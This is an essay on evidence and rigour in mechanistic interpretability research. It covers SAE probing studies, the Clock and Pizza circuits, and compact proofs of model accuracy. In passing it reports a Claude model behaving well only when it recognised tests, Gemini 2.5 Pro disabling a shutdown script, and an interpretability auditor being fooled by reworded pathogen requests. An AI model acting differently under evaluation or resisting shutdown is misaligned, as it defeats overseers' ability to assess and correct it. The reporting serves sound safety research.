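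Researchers also make the opposite mistake and continue for months because the results look bad. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team published in December 2025, recommends setting a time limit in advance for any exploration driven by curiosity. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working and drops it if there is no sign of progress. When the time is up, the researcher should ideally talk to someone outside the project. She may extend the deadline only once, by a fixed amount.

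One reader objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important discoveries, and asked others to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity without such limits, but its members disagree about how many. They defend the two weeks as a point for making a conscious decision, and they allow more time where experiments are slow. They also think many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas, but they base this on experience rather than data.

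### Matching the evidence to the claim

A single example can prove that something exists. Nanda's small network shows that a network can learn to add with trigonometry, if his account of that network is right. It is not evidence that most networks do.

To support a claim about what is typical, the researcher needs a random sample. If she draws 20 items at random from an SAE's dictionary and all of them have a clear meaning, she can be fairly confident that most items do, but not that nearly all do. Even if 14% of the items were meaningless, she would have about a 5% chance of drawing 20 meaningful ones.

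She also has to decide what to sample from. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out that the usual score for an SAE gives every dictionary item the same weight. If 99% of an SAE's items each responded to one particular pair of neighbouring words, and the other 1% were unintelligible but accounted for nearly all the activity, a random sample of items would make the SAE look excellent. A random sample of text would reveal the problem, because most of the items active on any given sentence would be unintelligible. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting items by how often they are active.

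A claim about how models work in general needs tests on different models, tasks and kinds of input. Another thousand inputs of the same kind add little. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a dictionary item that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms. It scored 0.99 at recognising English sentences containing the phrase "living room", on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. When they translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, and the item didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Testing more English sentences would have strengthened the mistaken impression that it detected the concept of a living room.

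### Structure, statistics or usefulness

Researchers who agree on all of this can still disagree about what counts as good evidence for an explanation. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn defend evidence that a researcher can see but not yet measure. They argue that young sciences start with such evidence. Robert Hooke, for example, saw cells through a microscope long before anyone had a reason to count them.

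Olah and Jermyn base their case partly on the weaknesses of numbers. Anscombe's quartet is a set of four small datasets with the same averages, spread and correlation that look completely different when plotted. A single number hides most of what is in the data, and researchers in a new field don't yet know which number to trust. Olah and Jermyn describe papers in which researchers invent a measure and evaluate it with great care, but don't establish that it tracks the property they care about. Summary scores also misled their own team by making a change to SAE training look promising, which the team discovered later by inspecting the features.

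They also argue that a statistic works best for choosing between a few known hypotheses, but interpretability researchers often don't know what the hypotheses should be. For example, a physicist in the 1800s who listed every explanation they could think of for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics.

Olah and Jermyn propose replacing significance tests with a search for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise, and that can't have come from the measuring method or any other source. Hooke's cells meet this standard even if he looked at hundreds of dull things first. They also give the example of the pattern of weights connecting curve-detecting neurons in an image-recognition network.

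The condition about other sources is hard to meet. Olah and Jermyn admit that some saliency maps fail it, because most of their structure comes from the photograph. The SAE latent that responded to "Stark" in a randomised network also fails, because its pattern came from the text. In both cases the researchers needed a control to find the source. A striking picture can therefore justify believing that structure is there, but to claim that the network learned it, a researcher also has to rule out the input as the source.

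*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets a stricter standard. It treats an explanation as an estimate, like the effect of a drug measured in a clinical trial. It asks researchers to compare the explanation with suitable null models, measure its uncertainty and state its scope, including whether the claim is about prediction or cause and which rival explanations remain. It also asks them to report how much of the network's behaviour even their best explanation gets wrong. These demands are easier to meet than they might seem, because researchers can estimate much of the uncertainty by resampling activations they have already saved.

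Under this standard, a researcher can still choose a question that suits her favourite answer, but she has to state the question, so readers can treat any convenient restriction in it as an assumption. The standard also exempts exploratory work, which leaves room for much of what Olah and Jermyn defend.

Nanda's team instead asks whether an explanation helps with something checkable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a good proxy task as one where success would make the researcher believe she had moved closer to her real goal. Testing a prediction that follows from her explanation and could turn out false is enough, even if the task has no practical use.

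In the team's main example, Anthropic researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. The researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

By the same standard, it can be better not to look inside the model at all. In another experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the model that shutting down came first, it always complied. They stopped there because the simple explanation had correctly predicted what would happen when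 they changed the instructions.

Critics doubt that success on a task is a safe guide. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the general approach but argues that it gives researchers no way to notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking the real goal. Nanda's team does warn about this, citing a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". The team recommends regular red-teaming to look for the problem, but doesn't provide a method of detecting it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who try to improve a score and understand a model at the same time end up pursuing only the score.

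*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the team's interest in usefulness but argues that a practical benchmark can also produce a false finding if it has no null model. For example, before treating the 8% in the Claude experiment as hidden misbehaviour, a researcher needs to check that subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size doesn't raise the rate as much.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

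Nanda's team reached its pragmatic standard partly through its work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a small number of dictionary items. The team improved these scores but could not say what an improvement would let anyone do. So it looked for a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and on which SAEs should have an advantage.

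Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. They expected a probe that read only a few meaningful dictionary items to ignore accidental patterns in the training data. A linear probe on the full activations uses thousands of numbers, so it has more chances to pick up such patterns.

They trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, using 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Some of the harmless ones paired alarming text with an innocent instruction, such as to count the words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and instructions that were not in the training data.

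The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE item did much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes that combined up to about 20 items were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but their scores fell more than the linear probe's on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

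The team then tried to improve the SAEs by training them further on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations. On familiar prompts, these probes scored within about 0.002 of probes trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts they scored 0.048 worse, or 0.039 worse after the SAE's extra training. So the SAE had lost information that mattered mainly for new kinds of prompt.

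The comparison was unfair to SAEs in one respect. The team inspected dictionary items and found that one of the best at separating the two classes was responding to question marks, and all the questions were in the harmless data. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from cleaner data that an SAE had helped produce.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison at about the same time, using 113 datasets that ranged from identifying front-page headlines to judging grammar. They imagined a practitioner who picks the best of five ordinary kinds of probe on one part of the data and tests it on another, then added SAE probes to her options. With plenty of training data, she would choose an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and her average performance would fall slightly. SAEs gave no overall improvement when data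 was scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than ordinary probes when the labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data.

Their most instructive result concerned an earlier report from Anthropic, which had found a slight advantage for SAEs on a single dataset. Anthropic's SAE probe used each item's highest activation anywhere in the text, while most probes read only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues copied this method and counted how often SAEs won:

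| SAE probe | Ordinary probe | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the last token | Reads the last token | 2.2% |
| Reads the whole text | Reads the last token | 19.6% |
| Reads either | Reads either, learning which tokens matter | 8.7% |

If the researchers had stopped at 19.6%, they could have reported that SAEs won nine times as often when given the whole text. Much of that gain came from using more text, which an ordinary probe can also do. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results like this one disappeared whenever the researchers worked hard on the baseline. "We really wanted SAEs to win!" they write, so they found this discouraging.

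The two studies are not fully independent. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. The studies also relied mainly on the same Gemma model and family of SAEs, so a weakness in those SAEs would have affected both. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from another team. Smith and colleagues also cited separate groups that had got similarly poor results when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models, steer their behaviour and detect deception.

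In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team was giving SAE research a lower priority. They said their own experiment would not have been enough to justify this on its own, and that the lack of convincing successes elsewhere worried them more than any single failure. They had also become less sure that their test was fair. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe.

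It was reasonable to stop here because the team was only deciding how to spend its time. If it was wrong, other researchers would still be working on SAEs and the team could return to them. The same evidence would not justify calling SAEs useless, and Smith and colleagues explicitly declined to do so. The linear probe's near-perfect score would also not be enough for a company to rely on it as a monitor, because the final test included only two new jailbreaks and real attackers would keep inventing others.

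### SAEs after the decision

The main defence of SAEs is that these experiments tested them on the wrong kind of task. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, such as detecting harmful intent, from tasks where the aim is to find concepts nobody has named. It accepts that SAEs may be the weaker tool for the first kind, since anyone with labelled examples can train a probe. It argues that they are powerful for the second, for example when an auditor wants to know which unexpected features of a job application influence a model.

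Nanda's team largely agrees. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits SAEs with helping researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with extracting a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. It recommends building a dataset once researchers have a specific concept to study.

But discovery needs baselines too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find that, in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have led them to the same flaw in the dataset. SAEs may still be more convenient, because they separate many features at once and researchers have already published descriptions of those features.

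SAEs had a clearer advantage on a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A single SAE feature often disagreed with the labels, and when three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, they judged a quarter of the labels to be wrong. An ordinary probe also revealed some of the errors, but the SAE feature was much more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. An SAE learns its features without labels, so the features are less likely to reproduce labelling mistakes.

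Work in 2026 has not settled why SAEs generalise poorly. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data, and most recovered fewer than a tenth of the known features, which suggests that the dictionaries themselves are often wrong. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that the fault may lie partly in how an SAE chooses items from its dictionary, which it does in one quick learned step. The older technique of sparse coding instead searches afresh for a small combination of items that fits each set of activations. In a toy example, sparse coding recovered all the hidden features on unfamiliar combinations, while even SAEs trained with the right answers failed.

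The same paper found, in a toy example, that linear probes can also fail on unfamiliar data when a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Their success on harmful prompts may therefore not extend to every task. But the toy example can't show how often this happens in real language models, where linear probes have mostly done better in direct comparisons.

Newer SAE designs have not yet changed that. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) introduced a version that beat the available alternatives on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, at both layers the paper examined. On Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, this version was only marginally better than earlier SAEs.

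## How does this kind of reasoning differ from mathematical proof?

When Nanda's team gave SAE research a lower priority, it had good reasons but nothing close to a proof. Nanda studied pure mathematics before he moved into machine learning, and he writes that he misses work grounded in "pure, universal truth". He also had to get used to choosing his next experiment without knowing the right choice, and he thinks no right choice exists. A researcher makes her best guess from noisy evidence, acts on it, and changes course if it stops looking like the best option.

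A short proof shows the kind of certainty he means. Any two odd numbers can be written as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, where m and n are whole numbers. Their sum is (2m + 1) + (2n + 1) = 2(m + n + 1), which is even. The proof covers infinitely many cases, and no later observation can overturn it. The researcher with the noun probe could test a million sentences and the next one might still surprise her. Terms such as "represents" are also too loosely defined for a proof to start from.

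Empirical machine learning and mathematics differ less in how researchers choose what to do next. A mathematician who wants to prove a conjecture doesn't know which approach will succeed, and may spend years on one that fails. Only the finished proof is certain, and mathematicians reach it through guesses, examples and mistakes that the published version usually leaves out.

### Definitions and exceptions

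Textbooks put definitions first, then the theorem, then the proof. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) that mathematicians often work in a different order. His main example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

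A mathematician could protect the formula by declaring that the hollow cube is not a proper solid. Lakatos preferred to ask which step of the proof fails. One well-known proof removes a face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube because its inner and outer surfaces are not connected. The counterexample therefore led to a better theorem, which requires that the surface can be flattened in this way and so makes clearer which solids it covers.

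Interpretability researchers revise their concepts in a similar way. They usually want the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, and may call a circuit minimal if removing any one part breaks it. Suppose a network's output is x, and someone proposes a circuit of three parts that contribute x, y and −y. Removing any one part changes the total, but removing both y and −y leaves the right answer. Hadad, Katz and Bassan use a similar example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) to distinguish four definitions of "minimal". The weakest requires that at least one part is indispensable, and the strongest requires that no smaller circuit in the network would work.

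Once mathematicians have fixed a definition, a single exception refutes a claim about all cases, but researchers usually keep a claim about a neural network despite a few exceptions. The best linear probe of Othello-GPT misread 0.4% of the board's squares, and nobody concluded that the network doesn't represent the board. Researchers have to judge how many exceptions to tolerate, and they should reconsider if a rival explanation accounts for those exceptions.

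### Evidence before proof

Mathematicians also weigh evidence. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), George Pólya studied how they come to believe a conjecture before they can prove it. One of his examples is Euler's search for the sum of one over each square number, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ⋯.

Euler knew that sin(x)/x equals 1 − x²/6 plus terms with higher powers of x, and that it is zero when x is π, 2π, 3π and so on, or minus any of these. If it were an ordinary polynomial, he could write it as a product with one factor for each pair of zeros:

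sin(x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying this out gives an x² coefficient of −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π². This has to equal −1/6, so the sum must be π²/6.

The expression is not a polynomial, and Euler had no justification for treating it as one. But π²/6 is 1.644934 to six decimal places, which matched a value he had already calculated by other means. He also tested the method on a series whose sum was known, which an experimenter would call a positive control, and it gave the right answer. Euler had good reason to believe his result years before he had a sound proof of it.

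Pólya's rules for such evidence resemble the use of likelihood ratios. A conjecture gains credibility when one of its consequences turns out to be true, and gains more if that consequence would have been unlikely if the conjecture were false. Six matching decimals, which are hard to explain as luck, can therefore be much stronger evidence than many thousands of agreeing cases, such as those found for the Mertens conjecture before it was disproved.

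The conjecture concerns a running total, M(n), over the whole numbers from 1 to n. Each number contributes 0 if it is divisible by a square larger than 1. Otherwise it contributes +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. In 1897, Franz Mertens calculated M(n) for every n up to 10,000 and conjectured that it always stays between −√n and √n. By 1979, computer calculations had confirmed this for every n up to 7.8 billion. Beyond n = 200, the total had never gone further than about 60% of the way from zero to either limit.

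Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985. M(n)/√n behaves like a sum of infinitely many waves, and it can exceed 1 only when many of them peak nearly together. Odlyzko and te Riele calculated 2,000 of the waves very precisely and proved that the ratio exceeds 1.06 for some n, but they did not find a particular one. In 1987, János Pintz proved that the conjecture fails somewhere below a number with more than 10⁶⁴ digits.

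The waves depend on the logarithm of n, which grows slowly. In 2016, Greg Hurst extended the search to 10¹⁶, over a million times further than the 1979 computation, and found no violation. But this only raised the logarithm from about 23 to 37. The checks were easy tests in the sense used for the noun probe, because the conjecture would probably have passed them whether it was true or false.

Specialists had doubted the Mertens conjecture long before it was disproved in 1985. In 1942, Albert Ingham showed that it could be true only if the frequencies of the waves were related by exact numerical relationships, and nobody knew why they would be. His argument didn't disprove the conjecture, but it turned out to be a better guide than billions of successful checks. A researcher who tests an explanation of a network on another million similar inputs should ask whether those inputs were ever likely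 to include a failure.

### What a proof checker certifies

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, implies a weaker version of Mertens's conjecture, in which M(n) eventually stays within n^0.51, or within n raised to any other power above one half. Computers had checked trillions of the Riemann hypothesis's predictions, but after the Mertens case mathematicians had good reason to want a proof.

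The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

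A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms by permitted steps, provided the checker works correctly. People still have to confirm that the formal statement of, say, the Riemann hypothesis means what mathematicians intend, but this is a far smaller job than checking the proof because they only need to read the statement and its definitions.

The checker also doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Reading the proof at one line per second, without a break, would take more than six months. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports computer checks that confirmed the result and describes a 76,000-line version of the proof, posted on 25 November. That version would take about 21 hours to read at the same speed. Both versions prove the same theorem, but people are much more likely to learn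 from the shorter one.

The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the aim of his field is human understanding. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check a very large number of cases. Thurston thought the proof caused controversy because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

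The same gap appears in research on neural networks. If a small network accepts only a few thousand inputs, a researcher can prove exactly how accurate it is by running it on all of them, but she will still not know how it works.

### Elegance as a guide

Mathematicians often treat elegance as a sign that they are on the right track. Nanda told The Inside View that the network he understands best is also the prettiest example he knows. But he warned that people who come to the field from theory tend to form "beautiful, elegant hypotheses" about toy models and never check them on real models, which are "messy and ugly and cursed".

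Sometimes a result looks messy because of the method of analysis. Researchers who study networks trained on arithmetic often use a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Networks that add need only a few frequencies, but networks that multiply seemed to need all of them, which suggested a less intelligible algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers had been using a transform suited to addition. Under the version suited to multiplication, networks that multiply also need only a few frequencies.

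These networks turn multiplication into addition. Suppose they work with remainders after division by 7. Every remainder from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁷. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ has the same remainder as 3¹, which is 3. Direct multiplication agrees, since 6 × 4 = 24 = 3 × 7 + 3. A researcher who had accepted the untidy picture would have missed this algorithm, which is as neat as the one for addition. But expecting every network to be neat may lead a researcher to invent an algorithm that isn't there, so an elegant idea still needs testing.

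### Two ways to add on a clock

Several teams have studied networks trained on modular addition and related problems, and have disagreed about how these networks work. The networks are small enough that researchers can both run experiments on them and prove theorems about them.

The network that Nanda reverse-engineered adds numbers from 0 to 112 and wraps around at 113. It places them on five circles, each with a different step between neighbouring numbers. If the inputs are a and b, the score for each possible answer c is approximately

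score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where wₖ is the step on circle k and αₖ is a weight. For the right answer, a + b − c is zero or a whole number of turns, so every cosine equals 1. For wrong answers, the cosines from different circles partly cancel.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence. The network's weights and activations repeated in regular waves. Its output weights used almost only the five frequencies. Most individual neurons closely matched simple combinations of sines and cosines of a single frequency. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores, and replacing the scores with it slightly improved the network's answers.

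In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to a network's design can produce a different algorithm. They confirmed that a standard network adds angles, which they call the Clock algorithm. But when they fixed the attention heads to give every token equal weight, the network used the Pizza algorithm instead.

This algorithm adds two numbers by finding the midpoint between them on the dial. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies towards 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on a clock, and both midpoints lie on the line through 1 and 7. Every other pair that adds up to 2 also has its midpoint on that line, so the line identifies the answer.

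The method fails for opposite hours. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums differ. The network uses several circles with different steps to reduce this problem, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with only one circle, it got 33% of its answers right.

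The two algorithms predict different scores. The score for the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are in the Pizza algorithm, where a midpoint near the centre gives a weak signal, but not in the Clock algorithm. On the altered network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like good support for the Clock explanation, with some tolerable exceptions.

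This result refuted the idea that all networks trained on this task learn the same algorithm, but not Nanda and colleagues' account of their own network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) returns to the idea of a shared algorithm at a more general level, by looking for a single abstract algorithm behind the different circuits.

Neither study had explained how the network's neurons carried out the crucial step. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained it for the Pizza algorithm in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). They showed that the neurons together approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one narrow rectangle. The exact area, worked out by calculus, is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), as the algorithm requires. They also proved limits on how far the sum of the rectangles could differ from the exact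 area, without running the network on every input.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Addition on a clock is an example of a mathematical group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The 120 ways to reorder five objects form another group. A network can learn to take two reorderings and output the single reordering equivalent to doing both in turn.

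Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such a network represents each reordering as a matrix, or table of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. In their account, the network then multiplies the product by the matrix that would undo each possible answer. For the right answer, this gives the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The network scores each answer by the sum of the numbers on the final matrix's diagonal, which is largest for the identity. Rotations on a circle are a special case of this method.

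They gathered the same kinds of evidence as the earlier study. Two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores, the input and output weights consisted almost entirely of those two sets, and the researchers could extract the multiplied matrices from the activations. Removing the parts that mattered under their explanation harmed the network's performance, but removing the rest did not.

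Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design on the same group and reached a different conclusion. They found that each neuron checks a simple property of the combined reordering. The easiest to follow is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps:

| First reordering | Second reordering | Input to the neuron | Combined reordering |
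|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | Odd |

The total is zero exactly when the combined reordering is even. Other neurons do the same for properties such as "the first object ends up in fifth place", and enough of these properties together identify the answer. Reorderings that share such a property form a coset.

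Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Removing every neuron that did not fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. If the networks depend on the cancellation to zero, reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons should not hurt accuracy, but reversing only one should hurt it severely. Accuracy was 100% with both reversed and 0% with only one reversed.

They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fit their own explanation. Chughtai and colleagues had attributed the network's scores to matrix multiplication, but the same scores could arise if the network was counting how many cosets the true answer shared with each candidate. Stander's team looked for the multiplication itself and found it only in the simple case of even and odd. In their acknowledgements, they thank Nanda, a co-author of the study they criticised, for telling them to "not hold back for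 fear of offending [him]".

Both teams had studied weights, activations and ablations, and had access to every possible input. They still disagreed because much of their evidence fitted both explanations.

### How an explanation can shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed another way to judge an explanation. A researcher who understands a network should be able to prove its accuracy with less work than it would take to run the network on every input.

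Researchers trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

The team used this explanation to avoid checking most inputs. Because of how attention combines numbers, a network that is right on certain simplified inputs, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on more complicated ones, so the proof has to cover only the simplified inputs. An even shorter proof treats many small numbers together, because they receive little attention.

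| How the proof works | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95% |
| Also groups the small numbers | 2 million | 70% |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of one sum | 2 million | 35% |

These are averages over the 151 networks. The true accuracy is 99.9% in every row, and the lower figures are the accuracies each proof could guarantee. A proof can always ignore the network and guarantee 0%, so an explanation is useful if it allows a shorter proof with the same guarantee or a higher guarantee at the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the guarantee as a score for the explanation's accuracy and the proof's length as a score for its simplicity.

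An ablation might set the parts of a network that an explanation leaves out to average or random values, but a proof has to allow for the most harmful values those parts could take. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of about the same length gave higher guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

### What the proofs settled

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wilson Wu (not the Wu who defended DAS), Jaburi and colleagues applied this method to the dispute about reorderings. They concluded that both earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together.

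In their account, the matrices shuffle a small set of points among themselves. For five objects, the simplest set is five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the circuit needs a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. This also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another set of the same size. The less common set needs at least ten points, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

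The proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads its closest rival in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones in a way that reduces this lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

If the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network, and the difference between the idealised and real networks can reduce this lead by at most 4, the real network must also be correct. The explanation shortens the proof because the idealised network treats all 14,400 pairs of reorderings equivalently, so a single run establishes the lead for all of them.

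Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tried to prove the accuracy of each:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| The new explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| The coset explanation | 0% | Not reported |

Although the average was 50.4%, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for most of the others. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that many of the networks didn't match the explanation, for example because neurons for some pairs of points were missing. The failed proofs revealed a gap in the researchers' understanding, even though every network fitted the two earlier descriptions of its individual neurons.

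Trying every input takes about two seconds and is enough to show that the networks are accurate, so these proofs are useful instead as evidence for the explanation. A proof can guarantee high accuracy only if the real network stays close to the idealised one on nearly all inputs, which is much less likely to happen by chance than a good correlation.

The 0% result for cosets doesn't show that the coset explanation is false, and Wu and colleagues' own account implies that the neurons do respond to cosets. The explanation leaves much about the weights unspecified, and the researchers had to assume the worst case for all of it in their proof. They also had to decide how to translate an informal explanation into a proof, and they acknowledge that a less pessimistic translation might have given a better result.

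Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold. The results went in the same direction as before, so passing the interventions only weakly supported the explanation, though failing them could have refuted it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other, because a high guarantee strongly supports an explanation and a failed intervention is strong evidence against one.

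Each proof covers one particular set of weights, so the claim that networks often learn this algorithm is still an empirical finding. The success rate of 45 networks out of 100 is a measurement with the usual sampling error, and it could be different for another group or network design.

### Why unexplained noise blocks scaling

Compact proofs are hard to extend to large models because small unexplained errors add up. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each of size 0.1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically total about 1. But unless a proof can rule out that they all have the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 10. Errors can also grow from layer to layer. If each layer could double an error, the proof has to allow for a factor of about 1,000 after ten layers, even if the error hardly grows in practice.

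Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in a network with only one layer. Its attention depends on a product of several matrices, and replacing that product with a simple approximation caused little error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They suggest accepting arguments about what typically happens as one remedy, though this would give up some of the certainty of a proof.

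Researchers have also had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how they could automate this with a crosscoder, a type of SAE that rewrites the activations of several layers using one shared dictionary. The main difficulty is that several dictionary items can affect the same neuron. Suppose two items contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron outputs 1, but treating the two contributions separately gives 3 + 0 = 3, so the proof has to allow for an error of 2.

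The researchers therefore trained crosscoders so that one item would dominate each neuron's input. In a small model that writes children's stories, they raised the largest item's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still reconstructed the activations almost as well. They obtained informative guarantees for a single block of neurons, but the errors for the whole model were still too large to guarantee anything.

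### Guarantees for parts of larger models

Other researchers have tried to prove something narrower, that an explanation holds for small changes to particular inputs. Hadad and colleagues do this for circuits in image-recognition networks. They use verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous range. Circuits that researchers had found by testing sample images failed under extremely small changes to the input. Testing more images might not have revealed this, because a range contains infinitely many inputs between any two samples.

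In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff applied verification to replacement networks in language models. A replacement network is an easier-to-read stand-in for part of a model, such as an SAE or a transcoder, which imitates what a block of neurons does to its input. Researchers read the stand-in's features and treat them as a description of the model.

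In one example, a safety auditor sees features about growing a pathogen and blocks the request. After a small change of wording, the main features are about workplace culture, and the auditor would let the same request through.

Ladner and Althoff tested such changes on five models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change, scoring the overlap from 0 for none to 1 for identical sets. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap averaged 0.37 for an SAE on GPT-2, or about 11 of the 20 features unchanged. An SAE on Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.78. When an AI model reworded the whole sentence, the scores fell to 0.13 and 0.54.

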